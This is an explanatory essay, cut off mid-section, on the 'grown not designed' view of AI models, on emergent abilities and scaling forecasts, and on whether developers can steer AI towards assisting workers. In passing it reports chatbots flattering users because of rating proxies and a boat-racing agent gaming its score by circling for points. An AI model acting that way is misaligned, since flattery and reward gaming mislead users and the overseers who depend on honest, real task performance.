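# Unplanned capabilities in AI models and the limits on steering AI's economic effects

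## What does it mean to say that AI models are grown rather than designed?

Large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, get their abilities from training on data, not from instructions that programmers write line by line. The companies that build them choose what to train on and what to reward, but they have no list of everything the finished model will be able to do, and they discover much of it by testing. People in the industry often describe this by saying that models are "grown". Some of them conclude that a company cannot choose to build AI that assists workers instead of AI that replaces them, because it does not choose abilities in that way. Many economists disagree, including Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson. At an event held by The Hamilton Project, an American economic policy programme, they argued for "pro-worker" AI that makes people's skills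 more valuable. The word "grown" covers several claims, and telling them apart requires knowing what developers do when they train a model.

### How training works

A language model is a very large calculation that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. The numbers in the calculation that training can change are called parameters, or weights. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, work through the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a model Meta released in 2024, in *A Full Description of an LLM*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Newer models are more capable, and many use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, but outsiders know Llama's exact structure because Meta published its weights.

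Llama has 405 billion parameters. Its vocabulary holds 128,256 tokens, and the model stores 16,384 numbers for each, or about 2.1 billion parameters in total. A text passes through 126 layers. In each layer, an "attention" step updates each token's numbers using information from the tokens before it, so a word with several meanings can get different numbers in different contexts. A "feed-forward" step then expands each token's 16,384 numbers to 53,248 and reduces them back to 16,384. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a probability for each token in the vocabulary.

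At the start the weights are random and the predictions are worthless. Pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, corrects them against real text. The training program already has the token that comes next in the text, so it can score each prediction with a single number, the loss:

loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. A model that guessed evenly across Llama's whole vocabulary would have a loss of about 11.8. The program averages the loss over a batch of text and works out, for every weight, how the average would change if that weight moved slightly. Then it moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

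new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the loss for that weight)

This procedure is called gradient descent. Llama's training repeated it over 15.6 trillion tokens, which took roughly 38 septillion arithmetic operations (38 followed by 24 zeros). No engineer chose any of the 405 billion values or decided what the 16,384 numbers for a given word should mean.

The formula for the loss contains nothing about grammar, arithmetic or translation. But a model that has to predict a French sentence printed beneath its English original will do better if it can translate, so a process that only lowers the loss can produce that ability.

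After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers train it to do so in post-training, the name for all later training. In the simplest method, people write or select good answers to requests, and the model trains on them with the same loss as before. People also rate the model's own answers, and training adjusts the weights to make the kinds of answers they liked more probable. These ratings are an imperfect measure of what a developer wants. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, also from their supplement, that such data do not distinguish helping a person from getting the person to say they were helped. They attribute the flattery of recent chatbots partly to this.

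The remaining method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), uses an automatic check instead of a human judge. The model attempts a task, usually many times, and the check determines which attempts succeeded, for instance by running tests on code or comparing a number with the known answer. Training then makes the sequences of tokens that led to success more probable and the others less so. The tasks, the tools the model may use and the automatic checks together form a training environment. The developer defines what counts as success, but the model learns how to achieve it through training.

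### What developers set and what they do not

Developers set:

- the architecture, meaning the kind of network, the number of layers and how the parts connect;
- the training data, including what to leave out and how much code, say, to mix in with web pages;
- the objective, which in pretraining is the loss on the next token;
- the rewards and training environments of post-training, and the instructions that human raters follow;
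- the tests that they run on a model before release.

They do not set:

- the value of any individual weight;
- the internal procedures by which the weights turn a question into an answer;
- the full set of abilities that the finished model has.

Even when developers choose parts of a model's design, they often do so by trial and error. Llama's feed-forward step uses a formula called SwiGLU, which came from a comparison of many variants. Yudkowsky and Soares relate that its inventors offered no explanation of why it worked and credited "divine benevolence".

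Researchers have to discover a model's internal procedures after training. In a November 2024 interview, published in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah gave the example of a car detector in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network of about 10,000 neurons. His team traced the detector's connections and found that it responds to windows in the upper part of an image and wheels in the lower part. Nobody programmed this method of recognising a car. For large language models, the work has much further to go. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that did much to spread the word "grown", reports that the company had found over 30 million distinct concepts, or "features", in a medium-sized commercial model, and suggests that even a small model might contain a billion.

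A model's full set of abilities matters most for economics. Developers expect a new model to write better code than the last one, and they train for it, but they don't have a complete list of what it can do. Researchers still dispute whether new abilities arrive suddenly or build up in ways people could have foreseen.

### Where the wording comes from

Amodei writes that Olah is fond of saying that AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Olah had explained the idea earlier, without the image of growth, in a February 2023 talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, which compared training with ordinary programming. A programmer turns a goal into readable source code, and a compiler turns that code into a working program. Training turns an objective directly into parameters, with nothing like source code in between. Olah later said on the Lex Fridman Podcast,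 "we don't make them, we grow them." In his account, people make both the architecture, which is a scaffold for the network's circuits to grow on, and the objective, which is the light they grow towards.

Amodei's essay compares developing a model to gardening. A gardener controls the water, sunlight, trellis and choice of species. A developer controls the basic architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, while the mechanisms that do the thinking "emerge organically". The comparison also appears outside Anthropic, in Quanta Magazine's *Why language models are so hard to understand* (2025), where Martin Wattenberg, a language-model researcher at Harvard, remarked that you can grow a tomato plant from seed, water it and weed it, and still not know how it works.

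Yudkowsky and Soares titled a chapter "Grown, Not Crafted" and took the contrast further than Olah had. In their supplement, *Resources for Chapter 2*, they argue that developers act like natural selection and not like engineers at all. Natural selection kept the squirrels that happened to hoard nuts, without giving any squirrel a plan for the winter. Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned with what an AI will end up pursuing.

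Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, took up the wording in an October 2025 speech at a conference in Berkeley, published as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025). He called the technology "more akin to something grown than something made". Clark said that developers set the right initial conditions and get something too complex for them to have designed. Each time they grow a larger system, he said, they test it and find that it is much better at economically useful things. Amodei returned to the image in January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, but applied it to getting a model to follow instructions, which he called more an art than a science.

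So "grown" has stood for at least four things: mechanisms that nobody designed, drives that nobody intended, obedience that is hard to instil, and abilities that increase with scale. These are easy to confuse, and Wattenberg's tomato shows why they should be kept separate. The grower cannot explain how the plant works but knew it would be a tomato, and chose tomatoes over beans. A forum commenter under *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* similarly groups trained models with plant cultivars and most pharmaceutical drugs, as engineered artefacts whose behaviour cannot readily be explained. A drug company may not know how its compound works and still decide which disease to target. Ignorance of a model's inner workings therefore does not by itself show that its makers cannot choose what it will be good at. That conclusion requires the claim about abilities, which is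 the closest of the four to Clark's use of the word.

In *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, Sean Trott, who studies language models, separates the two kinds of ignorance. The first is about abilities. Models can do things that their makers did not explicitly train them to do, such as producing text consistent with what a character in a story does and does not know, and there is no thorough account of which abilities to expect. The second is about mechanism. People can read every weight and still not know which weights do what. Trott imagines a machine of cogs and levers that someone trains to emit certain patterns of exhaust fumes. It learns to do this, but it also unexpectedly turns out to drive. Its makers know what they trained it for, but they can only guess why it drives and which cogs are responsible.

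Trott thinks the metaphor quickly conveys how people can create something without fully understanding it, but does not explain what they fail to understand, or why. He would rather say directly that engineers know what they train a model to do and how they train it, but do not always know why it ends up doing other things, or how it does them.

A different objection is that talk of growing hides human decisions. A company assembles the dataset, hires the raters and writes the tests that determine rewards, whereas soil and sunlight are simply there. Clark's own speech includes an example. In December 2016, he and Amodei, then both at OpenAI, published a recording of a boat-racing game in which the program steering the boat had learned to ignore the finishing line and circle in the middle of the course, crashing and catching fire, to keep hitting the same high-scoring barrel. Nobody designed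 that behaviour, but somebody had decided to reward the score rather than finishing, and a different reward would have produced different behaviour. The wording can also affect whom people hold responsible. After xAI's chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares, in *What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?*, contrasted the idea that its builders had deliberately instructed it to do so with the realisation that AIs are "grown". This contrast leaves out cases where a developer causes a behaviour through its choice of data or rewards without asking for it.

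The objection has less force against the original texts than against the slogan. Olah and Amodei both mention the human role, and Trott thinks the verb rather helps here, because people grow plants for food and the word reminds readers of the farmer. "Grown" also describes present methods, which may change. Eric Ho has a product to promote, since his company Goodfire sells tools for looking inside models, but he says in Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* that the aim is to design networks intentionally instead of just growing them.

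### Abilities, tendencies and uses

The economic argument requires distinguishing a model's capabilities from its propensities, which the metaphor does not do. A capability is something a model can do when someone prompts and equips it well, whether or not it normally does it. A propensity is something a model tends to do in ordinary use, such as refusing, asking questions or finishing a task alone. For example, a model with the capability to draft a complete legal brief may have a propensity to produce it at once or to ask the lawyer about the facts of the case first, depending on its post-training.

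Automation means using a system to do a task in place of a person, and augmentation means using it to help a person do the task. A lawyer who files the model's brief unread has automated the drafting, while one who writes the brief and asks the model to check it for weaknesses has augmented their own work. Steering means deliberately trying to change which economic effects AI has, whether through the model, the product built on it, the terms of access or public policy.

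### Clark's argument

Clark made the economic case in a discussion about AI and workers dated September 24, 2025, less than three weeks before he published his speech about growing AI models. American Compass, a conservative US think tank, published the discussion in its collection *For Whom the Machine Toils*. The other speakers were Oren Cass and Chris Griswold of American Compass and Matt Sigelman of the Burning Glass Institute, which analyses labour-market data.

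In the American Compass transcript, Cass asks whether it would ever be wise to slow AI down by regulation so that workers have time to adjust. Clark answers that the difficulty is both AI's speed and its spread in every direction at once. He grants that companies have "a small amount of choice" about where to push the technology, and mentions their efforts to make models better at formal mathematical proofs. But they make these choices amid what he calls a rising tide of general improvement, which is broad and increasingly deep. He says companies cannot steer their systems into particular parts of the economy because the systems are platforms that users can adapt to an arbitrary range of tasks, rather than tools made for particular niches.

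On this view, demand and ease of use determine where AI spreads. Clark cites Anthropic's Economic Index, the company's own statistics on how people use its models. AI spreads fastest where its output is valuable and ready to use. It spread quickly in programming because working code needs little further effort, whereas somebody who gets good gardening advice still has to "move some dirt around".

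Clark was less categorical later in the conversation. He said that if change comes very fast, people may want to ask AI firms how far they can shift the balance between augmentation and automation. He added that those who expect very powerful AI soon doubt that such a shift would have much effect, at least for long, and that opinion inside Anthropic had gone back and forth. Griswold replied that nothing about the outcome was inevitable. Sigelman doubted that automation and augmentation are opposites, and thought employers have most of the control.

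Written out as a chain of premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. Models acquire abilities that their developers did not specify.
2. These abilities rise together, so that general progress in training improves most of them at once.
3. Developers cannot cleanly add or remove a single ability.
4. Assisting a worker and replacing a worker draw on the same abilities.
5. Therefore, acting on the model is a weak way of steering AI's economic effects.

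Clark does not state every part of this argument. He explicitly claims that ability rises generally, and Amodei goes further in *The Adolescence of Technology*, writing that more computing power and more training tasks improve essentially every cognitive skill the company can measure. The claim about unspecified abilities comes from the speech on growing and does not appear in those words in the American Compass discussion. Clark does not state the third and fourth premises in that discussion either, but they are the most natural way to connect what he says to his conclusion. Because he allows for some choice, the third premise must mean that developers have imprecise control, not that they have none.

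The argument depends heavily on the claim that assisting workers and replacing them draw on the same abilities. If the claim is true, even a company with perfect control over its model's abilities could not make the model worse at replacing workers without also making it worse at assisting them. The premises that abilities are unspecified and rise together would then hardly matter. If the claim is false, the argument depends on how precisely developers can change one ability without affecting the others.

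The premises also do not fully support the conclusion. They concern capabilities, but developers shape propensities as well. A model that habitually asked questions, explained its work and handed work back might have different effects from an equally capable model that did not. To cover the model as a whole, the argument must add that users can easily override such habits. Clark comes close to saying this in remarking that users can adapt the systems to almost any task.

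The conclusion also does not rule out other means of steering. In the American Compass discussion, Clark himself hoped for faster adoption in industries with poor productivity, and would consider taxing automation if AI came to earn large revenues with almost no human labour. Amodei, in an April 2025 essay, is more confident that people can steer AI. He writes that nobody can stop the technology's progress, but people can change the order in which they build things, the applications they choose and the way they introduce them.

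## Do models acquire abilities that nobody specified, and can they be foreseen?

The steering argument starts from the premise that models acquire abilities their developers did not specify. Researchers usually call such abilities "emergent", but they use the word in more than one sense. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) reviewed the literature in *Large Language Models and Emergence* and found that some researchers call an ability emergent when a benchmark score jumps suddenly as models get larger. Others use the word for abilities that nobody explicitly trained the model to have, such as legal reasoning and reasoning by analogy.

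Whether an ability appears suddenly is a separate question from whether anyone specified it. A small network trained on a single kind of puzzle may fail for thousands of steps and then solve the puzzle almost at once, even though the puzzle was its only target. Across several sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, answers to addition problems came steadily closer to the right digits, although nobody had set addition as a target. Whether anyone could have foreseen an ability is a further question. The philosopher Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, also separates it from whether developers trained for the ability directly.

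An ability that a developer did not specify can still come from the training data. A model can learn addition from web text only because people wrote out worked sums there. For this reason, Krakauer and colleagues call language models "knowledge-in" systems, whose abilities come from rich structure in their data, and they think ordinary words such as "learning" cover most of what the literature calls emergence. They also report a proposal that many apparently separate abilities come from one predictable improvement, which is that larger models make better use of examples in the prompt. Even if both points are right, OpenAI did not choose addition as an ability. But an unspecified ability can later become a specified one, as arithmetic does when a company starts rewarding its model for correct answers.

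### Jumps that depend on the scoring

The best-known claim about sudden abilities comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). They defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, and collected cases where scores stayed near chance as models grew and then rose well above it. On a test of short arithmetic problems, GPT-3 scored close to zero in versions with fewer than 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA did so in versions with fewer than 68 billion. On Word in Context, which tests whether a word means the same thing in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested a different one. Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM later beat chance without that redesign.

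In the same paper, Wei and colleagues observed that pretraining does not explicitly include such tasks, and that researchers probably do not know all the tasks a model can do from a prompt. So both senses of "emergent" were present from the start. They also warned that the size at which an ability appears is not fixed, since better data might lower it. For example, in one of their cases, training on written instructions hurt models of 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at around 100 billion, but another group soon got the same behaviour from smaller models of a different type.

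In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose that a correct answer is ten tokens long and that the test gives credit only when all ten are right. If each token has the same chance p of being right, independently of the others, then

chance of a fully correct answer = p × p × … × p = p¹⁰

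| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | about 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 2 | about 11% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | about 60% |

Between the top row and the middle one, the model eliminates three of every five errors, but its score rises by only 11 percentage points. Eliminating another one and a half of the original five raises the score by 49 points. A researcher who looked only at the right-hand column would see almost no improvement and then a large jump. Small tests make this worse, because a model with a success rate of 0.1% has about a 91% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions.

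Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wholly correct answers, the jump disappeared from the same outputs. When they kept the strict score but added many more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. They then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, one for exact matches and one for multiple choice. They also produced a "sudden" ability in an image network by counting a reconstructed picture as a success only when its error fell below a chosen cutoff.

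Their formula treats errors as independent, which they admit is false, and they do not deny that some abilities may appear abruptly. Schaeffer went further in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), saying of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming." That does not follow from the experiments, because a smooth curve is not a forecast when both the curve and the measure were chosen afterwards. Wei and colleagues had already found, for six BIG-Bench tasks, that the loss on the correct answer improved while accuracy stayed flat, and had noted that this did not tell them when accuracy would start to rise. The strict score is also not always an arbitrary choice. For many jobs the right-hand column is the relevant one, since a payroll clerk, for example, cannot use a total with one wrong digit.

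Later work also found jumps that remain under a different metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two broad multiple-choice knowledge tests during training, measuring both accuracy and the probability of the correct answer. Both began to rise only once the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. However, the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a re-analysis of public leaderboard results for 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones. None of the twelve benchmarks showed the classic sharp transition. These findings may be compatible, because leaderboard models come from many developers with different data. If each model had its own threshold, a plot of all of them together would look gradual.

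### The luck of the training run

Most of the early charts had one model at each size. But training involves chance, because a number called the random seed determines a model's starting weights and often the order in which it sees its data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when only the seed changes.

In one experiment, researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. They trained 200 models at each size. None of the smallest networks could handle the longer sums. Above a minimum size, most runs either clearly succeeded or clearly failed, and the share that succeeded rose gradually as the networks grew. Anyone who trained only one model per size could therefore see either a smooth curve or a sudden leap, depending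 on the random seed used for each run.

If successful runs score 90%, failed runs score 0, and a larger model raises the chance of success from 30% to 60%, the average over many runs goes from 27% to 54%. But the most common score jumps from 0 to 90%. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in their addition experiment. The runs still fell into two clusters when they used a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token of the correct answer, so strict scoring did not cause the pattern.

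Training a large language model 80 times would cost too much, so for a more realistic test the researchers took two small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, reset their upper layers to random values and continued training on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs of the half-billion-parameter model scored close to zero, below the 25% expected from guessing, because they did not produce answers in the required format. At 10%, the runs split into two clusters. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around or above the level of guessing, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached that level with a smaller share of questions. The sudden improvement was mainly in answering in the right format, which is far from knowing law or medicine. Still, the result shows that changing the training data, like increasing a model's size, can change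 the odds that it acquires an ability.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked at when an ability appears within a single training run and what changes inside the model at that moment. They used Pythia, a family of models whose makers published not only the finished weights but 154 saved versions, or checkpoints, from each run. The study covered five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each, and four simple abilities:

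- copying the last item of a repeated string;
- completing a word that had appeared earlier in the text;
- continuing a numbered list;
- working out which of two people in a sentence receives something.

For each ability, they wrote a prompt with one correct next token and searched for the earliest checkpoint at which the model ranked that token first. On the copying task, all ten models succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Some of the smaller models never did, although others of the same size, trained on the same data, succeeded. The models that learned the task did so at different points in training, with larger models learning it earlier on average. In each run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. Probability is continuous, so Schaeffer's explanation does not account for these jumps.

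The models changed in their attention step, which has many parallel parts called heads. Each head determines how much information every token takes from every earlier one. Before the copying ability appeared, the relevant heads spread their weight almost evenly across the earlier tokens. Afterwards, one head drew on the token just before the current one and another found the place in the earlier string that the model had to copy, which together made the task easy.

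To test whether the attention patterns caused the ability, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that had it with the last one that did not. They gave both the same prompt and, one head at a time, replaced the earlier checkpoint's attention pattern with the later one's, leaving all the weights unchanged. They then selected the 16 heads for which this had most raised the probability of the correct token and replaced all their patterns at once. The earlier model then performed the task almost as well as the later one. So it already had most of what the task required, but lacked the right attention patterns.

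The test goes back only one checkpoint, though, which late in training is 1,000 steps out of 143,000, so it does not show that the ability was latent for most of the run. The results are also for single prompts. Different prompts for the same task became solvable at different times, so a score averaged over many prompts would rise more gradually than the score on any one of them.

Baherwani and colleagues used artificial tasks, where they knew the ideal attention pattern, to see what makes it hard for models to find. Longer inputs delayed learning, and when each state of a simple rule-based puzzle had 512 cells, no model made any progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers nudged attention towards the right pattern, learning began almost immediately. They also gave models with 160 million parameters some preliminary training on artificial data. One ability then appeared earlier in all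 four seeds, but the ability to continue numbered lists showed no consistent gain. Developers can evidently influence when some abilities appear, even if they don't determine the exact timing.

### How many small jumps make a smooth curve

If individual abilities arrive in jumps, it may seem odd that the overall loss of a language model falls so smoothly as it grows. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that the smooth curve is an average of many small jumps. They assume that predicting text depends on a long list of separate skills or pieces of knowledge, that a model either has each one or does not, and that it learns the most useful first. The share of the text that calls for the k-th skill on the list falls as a power of k:

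share of text that needs skill k ∝ 1 / k^(1+α)

After a model has learned the first n skills, the loss it could still remove is the sum of the shares of all the skills it lacks, which comes to

remaining loss ∝ 1 / n^α

With α = 0.4, the value in the main experiment, doubling the number of skills always removes about a quarter of the remaining loss. If every skill takes up roughly the same number of parameters, loss falls in the same way as the model grows.

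The experiment used 500 versions of one puzzle, some common in the training data and some rare. In each version, the network had to determine whether three particular positions in a string of 100 zeros and ones contained an odd or even number of ones. Networks learned each version abruptly, roughly in order of how common it was, but the average loss fell smoothly. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, September 2026) repeated the demonstration with 64 tasks and found that the fall in average loss was 22.6 times as spread out as the fall in a typical task's loss.

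The pattern is less clear in real text. Michaud and colleagues examined Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. The loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but the loss on most improved at several sizes, as if many skills each helped a little. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) grouped examples whose loss changed in similar ways during training. They also found sudden improvements, in both arithmetic and English, that the overall loss curve concealed.

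This account explains how a company can predict its next model's loss quite well without knowing what the model will be able to do. It also partly explains the order in which models acquire abilities. According to Minniti and colleagues, a network acquires a skill sooner when more of the training examples call for it and when the network already has the simpler skills it builds on. When they changed only how often certain tasks appeared, networks switched from learning the component skills first to learning the full task directly. In principle, developers can therefore influence the order through their choice of data, but nobody has a list of the skills that ordinary web text calls for.

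### Forecasting scores

Forecasters usually work in two steps. They first predict a larger model's loss from smaller models, with a formula such as

loss = floor + A / (parameters)^a + B / (training tokens)^b

where the floor is the loss that would remain however large the model, and the other constants come from fitting the curve to models that already exist. Then they predict a test score from the loss.

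Forecasting even the loss takes more effort than the smooth charts suggest. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted such a formula to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one of 268 million. Small models are very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. Trying 16 combinations of settings at each size was too few to estimate the curve reliably, but 256 produced an accurate one. The researchers still caution that extrapolation compounds small errors.

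Most forecasts of abilities fail at the second step. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with loss on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, scores fell as the loss improved, went up and down, showed no trend, were too noisy to use, or jumped. Small differences in procedure could change the trend. Scores on a test of common-sense questions moved erratically in one group's experiments and followed a smooth curve in another's, though both groups had trained models on several of the same text collections.

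Other researchers get better results by predicting average accuracy or loss instead of accuracy on single tasks. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) averaged accuracy over five tests and found that models of different sizes, trained with different strategies, all fell on one curve when plotted against loss. For tests of mathematics, coding and trivia, on which small models score near chance, it used the loss on the correct answer, which keeps improving while accuracy is still flat. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), working with models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, found that accuracy was far noisier than loss. Averages are easier to predict partly because the irregularities of single tasks cancel out, but they are less useful to an employer or a regulator, who usually wants to know about a particular task.

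Researchers disagree somewhat about how much a model's loss reveals about its abilities. Lourie, Cho and their co-authors rely on earlier evidence that models with the same loss have the same abilities if their pretraining data are the same. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), however, cites a finding that models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially in performance. The condition about data matters because companies change their data from one model to the next, and models trained on different text can reach the same loss with different skills.

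The accuracy of a forecast also depends on how far it extrapolates. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested forecasts by withholding the results of the model trained with the most computing power and predicting them from models trained with less. On the benchmark it used, forecasts of how often the model would solve a problem were useful when at least some of the other models had been trained with about a hundredth of its computing power or more. When all of them had been trained with less than that, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable.

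### From small models to the frontier

Baherwani and colleagues say their findings may not extend to larger models or more sophisticated abilities, and Llama 3.1 405B is about a thousand times as large as the biggest model they studied. Small experiments can show that some jumps in ability are real changes in the model rather than effects of the scoring, and that identical training recipes can produce different abilities. They cannot show how large a model must be before it can run a company's accounts. Most of the experiments also stop at pretraining, and a forecast based on pretraining loss leaves out whatever post-training adds.

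It is hard to say whether the complicated abilities that matter for work would appear more or less suddenly than the ability to copy a string. A long task draws on many skills, and if these arrive at different times, progress should look gradual. But the task may succeed only if every step does. A model that gets each of twenty independent steps right 90% of the time finishes the whole task without error about 12% of the time, and raising the rate per step to 98% raises that to about 67%. The effect would be weaker for a model that can notice and repair its own mistakes.

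Chance could decide whether a particular frontier model acquires an ability at the edge of its reach. It probably has little effect on abilities well within a large model's reach, because in the small experiments every seed eventually succeeded at simple tasks once the models were large enough. A developer cannot easily find out whether chance made the difference, because it cannot afford to train its largest model ten times. Zhao and colleagues recommend that forecasters estimate both how likely a training run is to produce an ability and how well the model will perform if it does.

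### What the steering argument requires

The steering argument requires only that training for one thing, such as predicting text, produces abilities that nobody listed beforehand. The evidence for this is strong for pretraining. Most of the attention has gone to whether abilities appear suddenly, but the argument does not depend on that. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, GPT-3's ability to add grew smoothly, yet OpenAI still had not chosen it. An ability that OpenAI had set out to teach would not be an example, even if it had appeared overnight.

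The premise that models acquire abilities nobody specified covers less of the economy than it might seem to. Companies deliberately train models for some of the most valuable abilities, including programming, even if surprises come with them. The premise fits best where a model turns out to be useful in an occupation its developers never had in mind.

Predicting an ability would give people time to prepare for it, though it would not let a company control which abilities appear. A developer that expected a certain ability could test for it during training and decide on the terms of release before the model was finished. Colleges could revise a course, and a government could prepare support for an occupation before its employers changed how they hire. Current forecasts only partly serve these purposes because they are most reliable for averages over many tests, and an average does not show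 whether bookkeepers or translators will be affected. A more practical way to get warning for a specific occupation would be to collect examples of its tasks with known correct answers and track the model's loss on those answers across training checkpoints, because the loss can start to fall while the model still fails every task.

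## Do different abilities rise together?

The steering argument's second premise is Clark's rising tide, the claim that better training improves nearly every ability at once, so a company has little hope of directing its models towards some kinds of work and away from others. Researchers have examined this by comparing many models' scores on many tests, and by training a model on one kind of task and measuring how its performance on other tasks changes. The scores make AI ability look almost like a single quantity, but the training experiments give much weaker support for that.

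### One number for many tests

Psychologists found the same pattern in people. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single general intelligence, g, to explain it.

A common way to measure how far one factor dominates is principal component analysis. It puts all the tests on the same scale and finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between the test-takers, which here are models. This sum is the first component. The second captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. In the simplest case, where every pair among K tests has the same correlation r,

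share captured by the first component = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

Five unrelated tests would give 20%. A correlation of 0.5 between them gives 60%, and one of 0.875 gives 90%.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that one factor accounted for 90% of the variation in scores among 19 models on five benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics, coding and science. In tests of people, the share is typically 40 to 60%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) applied a related method to 156 models and ten benchmarks and found a share of 75%. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a share of only about half. It used a more varied set of tests and had to estimate missing scores from the ones it had.

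These percentages are not strictly comparable because each depends on the number of tests and how much the models differ in strength. The *ADELE technical blog* cites a 2023 study that found three factors rather than one: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The blog attributes such conflicting results partly to too narrow a range of tests.

Epoch AI builds on the common factor in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines dozens of benchmarks into one score per model. This allows comparisons between models released so far apart that any single test would be too hard for the older one or too easy for the newer one. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the formula at its core:

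predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, and each model has a single capability value. The fitting procedure finds the values that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 0.1, a model ten points higher would score 73%, and one twenty points higher 88%. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

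One number per model reproduces the actual scores well, but the points have no natural unit. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares them to IQ points, where the step from 115 to 130 is not really the same as the step from 85 to 100. A highly specialised model may also get a low ECI despite being very good in its own field.

### What general ability leaves out

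Epoch AI also found a second component, which was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if, for their general level, they were good at operating a computer and completing workplace tasks, and low if they were good at video, visual puzzles and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models and the five lowest were all OpenAI's, which is why it is called "Claudiness".

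Two different worlds could produce such data, according to the same analysis. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each must be developed separately, but developers work on many of them because customers want them. AI has resembled each world at times. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was superhuman at the game but could do nothing else, whereas early language models trained on ordinary web text overtook specialised systems on one language task after another. Epoch AI counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

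The pattern was still there in 2026. Epoch AI can re-estimate a model's capability from its mathematics or software scores alone, keeping the difficulty and slope of each benchmark fixed. Using this method, *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude scored higher in software than on Epoch AI's general index, and lower in mathematics. The mathematics gap may be closing, as Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both scored within a point of their general score. Anthropic may have worked harder on mathematics, or improvement may have spread there from other areas, and the scores don't distinguish between the two. The method also cannot show whether AI as a whole is progressing faster in software than in mathematics, because it scales every domain to rise at the pace of the general index.

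### Rising together without being tied together

Scores would be correlated across models even if no ability helped any other. Suppose that a company has one team for mathematics and one for law, that the teams share nothing, and that both raise their scores every year. Later models will be better at both subjects. If the spread in scores due to release date is twice the spread due to everything else, the correlation between mathematics and law is

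2² / (2² + 1²) = 0.8

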